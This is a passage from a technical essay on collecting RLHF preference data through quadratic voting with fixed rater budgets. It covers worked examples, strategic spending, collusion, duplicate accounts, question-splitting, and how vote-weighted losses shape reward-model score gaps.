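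Under the quadratic rule, equal total weight means that each rater's squared votes add up to the same number. Raters who spread their credits over more questions therefore cast more votes in total. With 100 credits, a rater who cares about only one question casts 10 votes, while one who cares equally about 25 questions casts 2 on each, or 50 in total.

### Five raters and two questions

Suppose five raters vote on two questions. Question one is how an assistant should discuss a disability that only one of them has, and question two is how long its answers should be. The rater with the disability disagrees with the other four on both questions. She values her preferred answer at 7 on question one and 1 on question two, while the other four each value theirs at 1 on question one and 7 on question two.

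Everyone has 100 credits and thinks a vote is equally likely to be pivotal on either question. Each of the four casts 10 × 1/√50 = 1.41 votes on question one and 10 × 7/√50 = 9.90 on question two. The fifth casts 9.90 votes on question one and 1.41 on question two. She wins question one by 9.90 to 5.66, and the four win question two by 39.60 to 1.41.

| Rule | Question one | Question two | Total value |
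| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person, one vote | The four win, 4 to 1 | The four win, 4 to 1 | 32 |
| One vote each plus a bonus vote | The four win, 4 to 2 | The four win, 8 to 1 | 32 |
| Flat price | The fifth wins, 100 to 0 | The four win, 400 to 0 | 35 |
| Quadratic price | The fifth wins, 9.90 to 5.66 | The four win, 39.60 to 1.41 | 35 |

With one person, one vote, the fifth rater loses both questions and gets nothing. Under quadratic voting, she gains 7 and each of the other four gives up 1. The total of 35 is the highest possible, because she has 7 at stake on question one and the other four have a combined 4. Each rater's values have the same overall size, √50, so the condition in Casella and Sanchez holds exactly.

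The bonus vote doesn't help the fifth person because it can only double her weight, and she faces four people. Casella's original storable votes could help her, depending on the order of the questions. If question one comes first and the four save their votes for question two, she wins question one by 1 to 0. If question one comes second, she can save her first vote and cast two, but the four still have at least one each and can outvote her.

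In this example the flat price produces the same winners as the quadratic price, but it would produce those winners even if the four cared nearly as much about question one as about question two. Suppose they valued question one at 6 and question two at 7. They would still put every credit on question two, and the fifth would take question one by 100 to 0, gaining 7 while the four lost a combined 24. Under the quadratic price, the four would win question one by 26.0 to 9.90.

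### When equal weight is fair

With the five raters, the vote produces the highest total value because none of them cares more than the others overall. It can fail to do so when one rater cares much more than another. Suppose two raters disagree on both questions, and the first has values of 8 and 6 while the second has values of 0.6 and 0.8. The first casts 8 and 6 votes and the second casts 6 and 8, so each wins one question. The total value is 8 + 0.8 = 8.8, but it would have been 14 if the first rater had won both.

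A developer who wants the highest welfare should therefore ask whether raters differ in how much they have at stake overall. Casella and Sanchez suggest that a large number of questions can make people's overall sizes similar. That is right if the differences come from which questions happen to be asked. When strengths are independent and evenly spread from 0 to 1, the overall size typically varies by about 37% from person to person with two questions and by about 4% with a hundred. But more questions won't help when one rater depends on the assistant every day and another opens it once a year, because the first has more at stake on every question and both get the same number of credits.

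A developer who defends equal credits as equal treatment can accept all of this, because elections also give people who care little about politics the same vote as everyone else. By that standard, a budget improves on one person, one vote because it lets each person decide how to allocate their equal share.

Relative utilitarianism, a version of utilitarianism that fits this view, puts each person's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding them up. Casella and Sanchez cite a 1999 paper by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens that derives it from a set of axioms. They note that people can easily manipulate it through false reports and that a common budget partly solves this. Quadratic voting scales preferences slightly differently, since it equalises the sum of squares over the questions on the ballot, while relative utilitarianism equalises the distance between a person's best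 and worst outcomes.

Each person's weight on a question depends on what else is on the ballot. If the painkiller question is the only one, everyone in Aston spends 100 credits on it and B wins by four to one, as in an ordinary vote. The result changes if the ballot also has a question about tone, which A's supporters value at 0.1 and B's supporters value at 0.5. Each supporter of A then casts 9.9 votes on the painkiller question, and each supporter of B casts just under 2. In every group of five, one supporter of A outvotes four supporters of B by 9.9 to 7.8. If B's supporters had valued the tone question at only 0.1, they would have cast 7.1 votes each on painkillers and B would have won easily. People's views of the painkiller answers are the same in all three cases, so whoever writes the list of questions has a good deal of influence over which answer wins.

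## Strategic spending, collusion and duplicate accounts

Without a budget, Ben could give his favourite painkiller answer a 10 and lose no influence on other questions. With a personal budget, a rater who overstates one preference has fewer votes left for the others. The rater with 100 credits and values of 8 and 6 got 8 and 6 votes by spending honestly, for an expected gain of 100p, where p is the chance that one more vote changes a result. If she spends as though the first question mattered twice as much to her as it does, she gets 9.4 votes on it and 3.5 on the second, and her expected gain drops to 96p.

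The penalty for small exaggerations is almost zero. If she overstated the first preference by 10%, she would lose about 0.1% of the gain. The budget removes the reward for exaggerating but gives raters little reason to be precise.

### Linking many decisions

In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) proved how well this idea can work. They used quotas instead of credits, so each person could report a strong preference only a fixed number of times.

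In their simplest example, two people choose between options a and b. Each person prefers one option by either 1 or 2, and all four preferences are equally likely. With only one decision, anyone with a mild preference will claim a strong one, so the best workable rule is a vote, with a coin toss when the two disagree. With 100 such decisions, each person must report each of the four preferences exactly 25 times. The option with the higher reported total wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

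A person who reports a 2 now gets her way seven times in eight, and a person who reports a 1 gets it five times in eight. Suppose the true strength of her preference is 2 on one decision and 1 on another. Reporting honestly is worth 2 × 7/8 + 1 × 5/8, or 2.375, to her. Swapping the two reports would be worth 2.125, and voting separately on each decision would be worth 2.25. She therefore reports honestly, and both people do better than they would with separate votes.

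The quota does force some false reports, because nobody's preferences will match it exactly. In this example, a person would have to misreport about 7 preferences out of 100, but only about 70 out of 10,000. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of forced errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of decisions. As K grows, the outcomes approach those of any target rule, provided that no other rule would raise someone's expected value without lowering someone else's. A person who reports as truthfully as the quota allows gets close to her target value whatever the others do. The method needs no money or comparison between people, since each person only sorts her own preferences.

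People may tell more lies than the quota requires, as Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) showed in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, correcting the original theorem's claim that they would tell as few as possible. Suppose a person must report each of the types A, B and C once over three decisions, and her true types are A, A and B. She could meet the quota with one lie by reporting A, C, B. But if the option that goes with C would be terrible for her on the second decision, she may prefer to report A, B, C, which takes two lies. The share of lies still falls to zero as the number of decisions grows.

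The result has strict conditions:

- The designer knows how often each person should hold each preference.
- Preferences are independent across people and across decisions.
- Each person's value depends only on her own preferences.
- Values add up across decisions.

None of these conditions fits ratings of a language model well. A developer doesn't know how often a given rater ought to feel strongly, and the same person's answers to two questions about disability will be related. Under quadratic voting, raters can spend their credits in any pattern, so the developer doesn't need to know the frequencies, but the theorem covers quotas and doesn't carry over to quadratic voting.

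### Saving credits on settled questions

Honest reporting in the example also depends on the person having similar beliefs about the other person's reports across decisions. If she knew that the other person agreed with her on a decision where she had a 2, she would win it anyway and could use her strong report on another.

The same thing happens with credits, since a rater's votes depend on which questions she thinks are close as well as on her values. If the rater with values of 8 and 6 is sure how the first question will turn out, she should put all 100 credits on the second, even though the first matters more to her.

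If forty raters all save their credits on a question that looks safe, a single opponent can win it with one credit. Each rater therefore has to guess how much the others will save, and sometimes no set of votes is stable. Suppose two raters disagree on three questions and value all three equally. However the first rater votes, she spends at most two thirds of her credits on the two questions where she spends least. The second rater can outbid her on both and win two questions out of three. The first can then do the same in reply, so there is no pure equilibrium, meaning a set of definite votes that neither rater would want to change alone.

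Georgescu and colleagues prove a narrower result about fixed-budget quadratic voting. In a single election with several possible outcomes, if everyone's values and votes are known, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the votes form an equilibrium, meaning that no voter would gain by switching to another ballot. The number of possible ballots grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, so instead of checking each one, the algorithm builds up a voter's best reply one outcome at a time while tracking the credits spent. The result doesn't show that an equilibrium exists or that voters would find one, and a developer can't run the check without knowing everyone's true values. Georgescu and colleagues also show that a voter can gain by putting more votes on another outcome than on her true favourite.

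In a large electorate, beliefs can also bias the result toward the likely loser. People tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think, so the likely loser's supporters expect a closer race and buy more votes. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) studied this effect for votes bought with money, measuring loss on a scale where a perfect rule scores 0% and a coin toss 50%. Quadratic voting lost at most 5% in Weyl's examples. In one modelled on California's 2008 referendum on same-sex marriage, it lost 4%, compared with 47% for majority voting. The analysis relies on a conjecture, and Weyl was about 75% confident in results of that kind.

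### Trading votes

Suppose two raters each care about a different question. Acting alone, each would spend all 100 of her credits on her own question, which buys 10 votes. If they agree to spend 50 credits each on both questions, each rater casts 7.07 votes per question, and both questions receive 14.1 votes. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* that this even split is the best the pair can do and multiplies each rater's votes by √2. If the raters on the other side had 12 votes on each question, the deal would reverse both results, although neither rater cares more about her question than before.

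Raters can also gain from less complete deals. Georgescu and colleagues describe two that leave the totals unchanged and make no member worse off. In the first, raters on opposite sides withdraw votes that cancel out. If five raters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an outcome, the total is 3 and the votes use 157 credits. Casting 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead gives the same total for 5 credits, leaving the rest to spend elsewhere. In the second, two raters trade one vote on each of two outcomes. A rater who moves from 10 and 0 votes to 9 and 1 uses 82 credits instead of 100, and her partner saves the same amount by moving from 0 and 10 to 1 and 9. Georgescu and colleagues expect opportunities for such swaps in almost every real election.

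Not everyone regards this as cheating. In *quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant points to the open coalition between the Teamsters union and the civil rights movement. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) compares collusion in voting to forming a political party, and suggests that no voting system may be able to avoid it. But a developer still gets distorted information from an open trade, because each trader spends half her credits on a question she doesn't care about.

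The economist Robin Hanson worries in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* that the advantage of voting as a bloc keeps growing with the bloc's size. A fixed budget limits this advantage. Ten colluders with 100 credits each can cast at most 100 votes on one question, the same number they would cast if each of them cared only about that question. There is no such limit when people buy votes with money. Weyl estimates that three to seven people with extreme views could do real damage in an electorate the size of California's if nobody expected them to collude, but that it would take roughly a thousand if everyone did.

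The usual remedy is to keep votes secret, because each trader has a reason to break the deal and the other cannot check. The table shows how many votes the pair casts on a rater's own question.

| | Her partner keeps the deal | Her partner breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She keeps the deal | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| She breaks the deal | 17.1 | 10 |

She gets more votes on her own question by spending all her credits there, whatever her partner does. If neither can see how the other voted, the deal should collapse. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion notes that this requires a rater to be unable to prove how she voted, even if she wants to. That is hard to ensure when people rate at home and can share their screens. It also conflicts with openness, because traders could check on each other if a published dataset linked votes to individual raters. Secrecy also does little to prevent deals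 between friends who trust each other.

### Duplicate accounts

One person can get a similar gain without a partner. If she splits her 100 credits evenly over four accounts, each account can cast 5 votes on the same question, for a total of 20 instead of 10. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that splitting a fixed budget over n accounts multiplies a person's votes by √n. Computer scientists call this use of duplicate accounts a Sybil attack. The gain is larger if every new account comes with its own 100 credits, as it would in a simple budget scheme. Four accounts could then cast 40 votes, the same fourfold gain as in an ordinary election.

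Bennett and colleagues estimated what the attack would cost in online organisations whose members vote with tokens they can buy. Using the ten most recent decisions at each of five organisations, they calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to match all the votes cast. At Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, the average was about $303 million with one vote per token and about $75,000 with quadratic votes and many accounts. With quadratic votes and only one account, $75,000 would have bought less than 0.4% of the votes needed. These estimates use past records, and a visible attack might have brought out more opponents.

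Charging a fee for each account weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. With a fee of c credits per account, an attacker with A credits can cast up to about A/(2√c) votes. With 100 credits and a fee of 1, the attacker can cast 50 votes from 50 accounts. Raising the fee to 4 cuts this to 25 votes. A fee of 25 would bring the attacker back down to 10 votes, but would leave an honest rater with the same budget only 8.7. An attacker who gets more credits also regains the advantage, because the attacker's votes grow in proportion to A, while an honest rater's grow only with its square root.

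Changing the voting rule doesn't help much either. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, consider rules under which nobody gains from casting a duplicate vote and nobody does worse by voting than by abstaining. Under these conditions, a second identical vote can never change the result, so the rule can't take account of how many people hold each view. They prove that such a rule can't treat all options alike unless it uses chance. Even then, according to a 2008 result by Vincent Conitzer that they summarise, the rule is nearly useless. It might, for example, draw two options at random, choose one if everyone prefers it to the other, and otherwise toss a coin. The proofs are about rankings, but the difficulty with counting identical votes applies to credits too.

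The remaining option is to check who people are. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes systems that link an account to outside credentials, require an introduction from a verified member or ask people to attend an event in person. Bennett and colleagues consider such checks necessary but insufficient, because attackers can buy credentials when enough is at stake. The checks can also intrude on privacy and exclude people who can't or won't enrol. A developer that employs its raters can check identity more easily than a public website can, because it has to know whom it is paying.

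### Splitting a question

The person who writes the questions can exploit the square root without any credits. *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025) points out that a voter with m credits gets √m votes if she puts them all on one proposal, but m votes in total if she puts one credit on each of m proposals. Likewise, if a developer replaces one question with four near-identical ones, a rater with 100 credits can spend 25 on each and cast 20 votes in total, instead of the 10 she would cast by spending all 100 on the original question.

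Everyone can do this, but the effects don't cancel out, because the first votes on any question use the least of a rater's budget, and people with mild preferences gain the most from having more places to cast them. In the example of the five raters, one had a disability and valued the question about it at 7 and the question about answer length at 1, while the other four had the opposite values. Suppose the developer asks one of these questions in four different wordings and adds up the votes.

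| | Votes of the rater with the disability on the disability question | Votes of the other four on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One wording of each question | 9.90 | 5.66 |
| Four wordings of the disability question | 19.95 | 21.98 |
| Four wordings of the length question | 9.62 | 2.85 |

Asking about disability in four ways makes her lose the question she cares about most. Her votes on it roughly double, but the other four people's votes nearly quadruple. She would also lose if each wording were decided separately. Asking about length in four ways helps her, because it draws the others' credits away from disability. A developer could accidentally cause either result by collecting more examples on one topic.

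Georgescu and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy of an option to an election leaves the winner unchanged. They assume that voters give the copy as many votes as the original and don't change their other votes, which a rater who has spent all her credits can't do. If she had given her favourite 10 votes, she could give it and the copy only 7.07 each.

Showing each rater only one wording, picked at random, would handle near-copies better. Each rater would face two questions as before, and adding up the votes across wordings would restore the result of 9.90 to 5.66. Someone would still have to judge which questions are close enough to count as copies, as clone-robust reward training also requires.

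Assigning unrelated questions at random would also disrupt vote trading. If each rater saw a random tenth of the questions, two traders would have a 1 in 100 chance of each seeing the question the other cared about. But the rater with the disability would then have only a 1 in 10 chance of seeing the disability question, so the budget would lose much of its purpose.

A flat rate, such as one credit per vote, would defeat all three attacks because 100 credits would buy 100 votes however people divided them among partners, accounts or wordings. But raters would then put all their credits on one question.

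### Discounts for voters who move together

Another defence keeps the quadratic price but gives less weight to support from closely connected people. The crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used such a discount since 2023 to distribute subsidies to projects. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, the algorithm places donors in groups and considers every pair of groups. A pair adds to a project's subsidy only if the project has donors who belong to the first group and others who belong only to the second.

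Suppose four accounts give $25 each to a project. The ordinary quadratic formula treats them as unrelated donors and adds a subsidy of $300, before any scaling to fit the available money, so the project receives $400 (20 squared). If all four belong to the same single group, the subsidy is zero and the project receives only the $100 they gave (10 squared), so the discount removes the entire advantage of splitting $100 across four accounts.

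Gitcoin had little information about its donors, so it grouped them by which projects they supported. Of 38 funding rounds after the change, 32 used the discount or a blend of the old and new formulas. All eight volunteer managers interviewed thought the discount distributed money better, though half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. In simulations with 25 donors, the discount produced higher welfare than the old formula, even when the groups matched the donors' real sympathies poorly.

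This evidence is about funding, and there is less evidence about voting. The Plurality Network, a volunteer group, has adapted the formula to quadratic voting. Its first version is a playful one that adjusts for voters' workplaces and their favourite ideology in a computer game.

One of the Gitcoin managers identified the main drawback, which is that people who reach the same conclusion independently also lose influence. This could be serious for raters. Ten people with the same disability might each put 100 credits on the question that affects them, for a total of 100 votes. A developer could not tell them apart from ten colluders, or from one person with ten accounts, by looking at their votes. If the developer treated them as one voter with 1,000 credits, their total would fall to 31.6 votes.

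Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas have the same problem. To stop collusion in groups of three or more, their method identifies people whose reports are more closely related than independent preferences would be, and replaces those reports with random ones. This is harmless if honest preferences are independent, as they assume, but real raters can honestly agree, and the method would then replace their reports too.

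### Whether raters can judge which votes matter

To spend credits strategically, a rater has to estimate how close the vote on each comparison will be, and is unlikely to manage that for thousands of comparisons. Even dividing credits equally is awkward, since 100 credits over 1,000 comparisons leaves a tenth of a credit for each, or about a third of a vote.

A rater who overestimates her influence by the same factor on every question still casts the same votes, because only her relative chances of changing each result affect how she divides a fixed budget. Uneven errors do matter. Weyl analysed voters who misjudge their influence by random amounts unrelated to their values, again with votes bought for money. In an evenly balanced electorate, his formula gives a loss of about 15% when the standard deviation of these errors is as large as their average. Majority voting would lose about 10%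 if values followed a bell curve, so quadratic voting can do worse than an ordinary vote when people misjudge their influence badly enough.

Raters' votes would be more informative if they had no idea which questions were close than if they guessed badly. A rater with no idea can only treat the questions alike, so her votes follow her values, which are what the developer wants to learn. This is a reason to hide running totals until everyone has finished. Hiding them won't stop raters from assuming that a famous controversy must be close, or an organised group from pooling what its members know.

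In ordinary reward training, each comparison shifts parameters that determine the scores of many other responses, so the comparisons don't have separate results. A rater would first have to work out how the model learns from a comparison to know whether her vote on it was pivotal.

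## Turning budgeted votes into a training signal

To train a reward model on votes, a developer has to decide what score gap a given set of votes should produce. The simplest method keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and multiplies the penalty for each rater's choice by the number of votes she cast. Let W1 be the total votes for the first response and W2 the total for the second. If no other comparison affects these two scores, the penalty for a gap of g in favour of the first response is

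−W1 log σ(g) − W2 log σ(−g)

Setting the slope to zero gives σ(g) = W1 / (W1 + W2), so the predicted win rate matches the first response's share of the votes, and the gap is

g = log(W1 / W2)

The other method treats each rater's votes as a number, positive for the first response and negative for the second, and penalises the squared difference between that number and the gap. The gap that minimises the total penalty is the mean of the raters' numbers.

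In the five-rater example, the rater with the disability casts 9.90 votes on question one, and the other four cast 5.66 between them. On question two, the four outvote her 39.60 to 1.41.

| | Question one (disability) | Question two (length) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap from unweighted labels | 1.39 for the four | 1.39 for the four |
| Gap from the vote-weighted loss | 0.56 for the fifth | 3.33 for the four |
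| Gap from squared error on signed votes | 0.85 for the fifth | 7.64 for the four |
| Net value at stake | 3 for the fifth | 27 for the four |

Unweighted labels make the two questions look the same. Both ways of using votes reverse the result on question one. Squared error also preserves the ratio between the questions, since 7.64 is nine times 0.85, just as 27 is nine times 3. The logarithm reduces that ratio to about six.

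The size of the budget affects only one of the two losses. If everyone had 400 credits instead of 100, they would cast twice as many votes. The squared-error gaps would double, and later training would push the language model harder toward the winners. The logarithm depends only on the ratio of the votes, so its gaps would stay the same.

### Lopsided votes and extra responses

The vote-weighted loss breaks down when one side gets no votes. If W2 is zero, the best gap is infinite, even if the only vote on the other side used a single credit. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) handles this for ordinary vote counts by adding a constant c to each side, so the gap becomes log((W1 + c) / (W2 + c)). With c at 1, one unopposed vote gives a gap of 0.69 and ten give 2.40. The gap on question one falls to 0.49, so a single unopposed vote still affects the scores more than the fifth rater's 9.90 contested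 votes.

Cho and colleagues tested this on online comments, where conventional training treats a 101–9 vote and a 15–14 vote as the same win. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) beat the starting model's answers 42% of the time, and the version with vote counts beat them 52% of the time. With a smaller model the difference was negligible. Their formula treats each vote as a separate person's judgment, so more votes mean more evidence. But ten quadratic votes can come from one person, so although the constant is still useful to dampen the effect of votes, it loses its statistical justification.

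Squared error has no such problem, as long as the developer counts the zeros. If one rater casts 10 votes on a question and four others look at it and cast none, the mean is 2, but dropping the four zeros would raise it to 10. The interface therefore has to distinguish a rater who saw the question and didn't care from one who never saw it.

With three or more responses to a prompt, votes also change which comparisons matter most. In the colour example, standard training ranked red above blue only because green was on the list. Suppose each person casts k votes on red against blue and one vote on each of the other two comparisons. Under either loss, red and blue tie when k is 2, where each person spends two thirds of their credits on comparing the two, and blue wins when k is larger. So a budget lets raters reduce the effect of an option they consider irrelevant by spending few credits on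 comparisons that include it.

### Reward models that use stated strength

As of December 2026, no published reward model appears to have been trained on quadratic votes. *Aligning AI with Public Values* (2024) reports on people who cast quadratic votes about how to govern language models, but these votes concern policy and are not a training signal. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) weights each rater separately in preference training, using the rater's chance of selection for a representative panel. The same weight applies to all of a rater's labels, so raters cannot move influence from one question to another.

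The tested method most similar to the vote-weighted loss comes from NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). Raters said whether the better response was slightly better, better or much better, and the researchers multiplied the Bradley–Terry penalty by 1, 2 or 3 respectively. They liken this to showing the model the stronger preferences more often. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, the weighted version scored 92.7 and the unweighted one 91.5. The later *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also from NVIDIA, kept the weighting.

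The weighting's advantage has been less clear elsewhere. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compared the weighting with an older method that requires a larger score gap for stronger preferences. The weighting had the higher average score in seven of twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Their own method, which learns from the data how large a gap each label stands for, beat the weighting in nine of the twelve. They object that nothing justifies the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A budget would address this objection differently, because each rater would choose the number and give up votes elsewhere in exchange.

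These results provide little evidence about raters who want different things, because Wang and colleagues removed most of the disagreement before training. For each pair, they averaged the three most similar labels. They then dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those labels were far apart and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Each remaining pair had one label, and on an isolated pair with one label the multiplier has no effect, since the best gap is infinite at any weight. The gain must have come from pairs that competed for the same parameters.

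*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids comparing preference strength between raters. It orders each rater's comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the score gaps to follow that order. With the MultiPref dataset, ordering by stated strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times did worse, perhaps because raters spent much of that time answering other questions. The largest gain, 3.0 points, came from ranking pairs by how many of the four raters agreed. But this only counts raters, so it would not have shown that Ana cared eight times as much as Ben.

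### What raters would pay

The fullest study of preference strength in language model training is by Whitfill and Slocum. They begin with an impossibility theorem, which states that no algorithm can always pick the best available model from data that show only which response won each comparison. Their proof uses two models, one better on a first prompt and the other better on a second. Two possible developers agree on both judgments but disagree about which prompt matters more. The developers' comparison data are identical, so any algorithm must give them the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them.

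The theorem assumes that labels record only which option a rater prefers, not how strongly. This is realistic because datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum point out. Zhao and colleagues prove that their own impossibility result holds even when raters make Bradley–Terry errors and scores are linear.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected over 25,000 of these judgments. The raters reported that giving an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than just picking the better response. One rater would have paid 6.34 to replace an error message with a proper answer about data structures, and 0.13 for a more formal explanation of the nuclear family. The training method, a variant of DPO, uses the squared-error loss with these payments in place of signed votes.

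The model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 55.92% lower squared error than the one trained on plain picks. A model trained on payments should predict them better, so the result mainly shows that the payments were not just noise. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments refute Bradley–Terry because they don't follow a logistic curve. This is weaker evidence, since Bradley–Terry describes the randomness in choices about one pair and doesn't specify how the gap between options varies from pair to pair.

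In their first downstream experiment, Whitfill and Slocum built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could judge each model as a whole. They then used training to choose a mixture of the two. The mixture favoured the model that the rater preferred, or was indifferent about, 90.3% of the time with payments and 83.3% with picks. In the 48 of 401 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. They say they piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated these figures.

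The second experiment used simulated preferences from a reward model. Training on the exact reward gaps produced a 50% higher average reward than training only on which response had the higher reward, and 2,000 steps of training on the gaps outperformed more than 14,000 steps of ordinary DPO. The third experiment used real human payments, which are noisier than exact gaps, and had more modest results.

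| Measure | Trained on picks | Trained on payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranks the rater's preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

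The pattern fits the theory. Payments didn't help the model get more pairs right, but they shifted its correct rankings from style to substance. The sizes of these effects are hard to trust because neither model ranked pairs much better than chance, and the results changed a great deal with the penalty for drift. At a tenth of the usual penalty, the payment-weighted figures were 47.2% and 75.6%. At two and a half times the usual penalty, both models got only 34% of pairs right.

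### Whether anyone faced a budget

The paper's first figure describes payments "out of a total fixed budget across all prompts", but nothing in the appendix suggests that a budget constrained raters. The instructions it describes asked raters for the most they would happily spend on each improvement and set no total. In some cases, raters instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum list payment from a fixed budget as an idea for future work.

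The payments were also hypothetical. Raters earned about $15 an hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, and giving a high answer cost them nothing. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from economics that stated and real payments don't differ very much. But that evidence concerns people buying goods for themselves, and someone who wants to steer a shared model has a motive to exaggerate, which those buyers lack.

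This matters less for the study's purpose than it would for a vote, because the study treats the raters as measuring a single developer's preferences. Each training pair had only one rater, and on a separate test set the raters agreed about 67% of the time. The study is good evidence that preference strength can improve training, but it does not test how people with conflicting interests would spend a limited allowance.

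### A budget applied afterwards

One step in their method comes close to creating a budget anyway. Because some raters might name larger sums than others, Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's payments by their standard deviation. Suppose a rater's payments on n questions are w_1, …, w_n, with plus and minus signs that depend on the random order of the responses. Over many questions the payments average about zero, so the division gives approximately

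w_j / √((w_1² + … + w_n²) / n) = √n × w_j / √(w_1² + … + w_n²)

This is the formula for a rater's votes under quadratic voting when she has a budget of n credits and every vote has the same chance of being pivotal. A rater who would pay $7 on half her questions and $1 on the other half has a standard deviation of $5, so her entries become 1.4 and 0.2. With 100 credits and one question of each kind, she would cast 9.90 and 1.41 votes, again a ratio of seven to one.

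As with a budget, a rater who doubles every payment changes none of her entries, and one who inflates a single payment shrinks all her other entries. A developer could therefore let people name any sums and still limit their influence. The developer would have to tell them about the division, though, because a rater who doesn't know that a large sum weakens her other answers has no reason to hold back.

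The implied budget is one credit per question. A rater who labels 1,000 pairs therefore gets ten times the credits of one who labels 100, and influence again depends on hours worked. Dividing by the square root of the sum of squares, without the n, would give everyone the same total. Like equal credits, the division also removes any difference in how much raters care overall. Losing that difference is harmless when all raters stand in for one developer, as Whitfill and Slocum assume, but not when raters want different things.

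### Learning how to combine graded answers

Both losses add up votes by a fixed rule, but a developer might instead train a second model to combine them. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, tested this with 39 crowdworkers in Thailand, who answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The task was to predict the distribution of 19 workers' answers from the answers of some of the other 20. One method pulled the average distribution toward a typical one, and the other used a small neural network.

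When Kagrecha and colleagues reduced the answer scale to two points, the network had almost no advantage, needing about 17 people to match the simple method with 18. With five points it needed 44% fewer people, and with eleven points 54% fewer. On losses closer to those of reward training, the reductions were 29% and 36%. They explain this by the network's ability to learn how each person uses the scale. A very low score from someone who is usually harsh means less than the same score from someone who is usually generous, and this difference is lost when answers have only two points.

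The network needs its own training data, which reduces the savings. In a worked example with 10,000 questions on a five-point scale, Kagrecha and colleagues estimate that a developer would need 20% fewer scores overall. The developer would also have to stop reducing graded answers to two or three levels before training.

Votes from a budget are finely graded, so they might bring a developer similar savings. But the network learns to predict other people's answers, and it can discount anyone whose answers don't improve its predictions. The rater with the disability disagrees with the other four on both questions. A network trained on a population like these five might give her 9.90 votes very little weight, although she gave up almost all her influence on question two to cast them.

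### Different prompts at different times

The five raters all see the same two questions. In ordinary data collection, each rater sees different prompts, and this alone changes what a vote means. Suppose two raters with identical views each get 100 credits to spend on four comparisons. The first rater's comparisons include one with an importance of 7 to her and three with an importance of 1, and she casts 9.7 votes on the important one. The second rater's comparisons all have an importance of 7, and she casts 5 votes on each. If the first rater's important comparison is also one of the second's, the first has nearly twice as much influence on it because her other comparisons matter less to her.

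Large random batches reduce this problem by making everyone's mix of important and trivial questions similar. They work less well when important questions are rare, because most batches won't contain one.

Raters also receive their questions one after another. A rater who expects 25 equally important comparisons should spend 4 credits on each, which buys 2 votes. If 50 arrive, she has nothing left for the second half, and if only 10 arrive, she leaves 60 credits unused. Committee members with storable votes also choose between spending now and saving, but they know how many meetings remain.

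A developer could let raters revise all their votes until a batch closes, although few people would want to reconsider hundreds of comparisons. Scaling each rater's credits to fit the budget afterwards is easier on the raters because nobody has to plan ahead, but a rater's early answers lose weight if she later meets something she cares about more. A separate budget for each week's batch would limit the guesswork, but she couldn't move credits from a dull week to an important one.

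The model also changes in the meantime. An and Du list this among the ways RLHF differs from an ordinary election, along with strategic feedback and a shift between the training data and the data the model later receives. If the developer retrains the model after each batch, a dispute that a rater wins in the first week may not come up in the second, and any credits she saved to defend her position would then be useless.

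### When one vote moves other scores

The gaps at the start of this section are calculated as if each pair had its own scores, but in a real reward model the pairs share parameters. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length. The rater with the disability prefers the longer answer on both questions, the other four prefer the shorter one, and the two pairs differ in length by the same amount. The model has to give both pairs the same gap.

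Across the two questions, votes for longer answers total 11.3 and votes for shorter answers total 45.3, a ratio of exactly four. The vote-weighted loss gives a gap of 1.39 in favour of the four raters on both questions, the same as with unweighted labels. Each rater cast 11.3 votes in total, so once the model merges the questions, the budget has the same effect as one person, one vote. Squared error is even worse for the fifth rater, with a gap of 3.39 against her on both questions, because the four care so much about length.

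A reward model that could also judge how an answer discusses disability could separate the two questions and restore her win. Real reward models can make much finer distinctions than length, but their comparisons still interfere with one another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during an ordinary DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of the comparisons rose.

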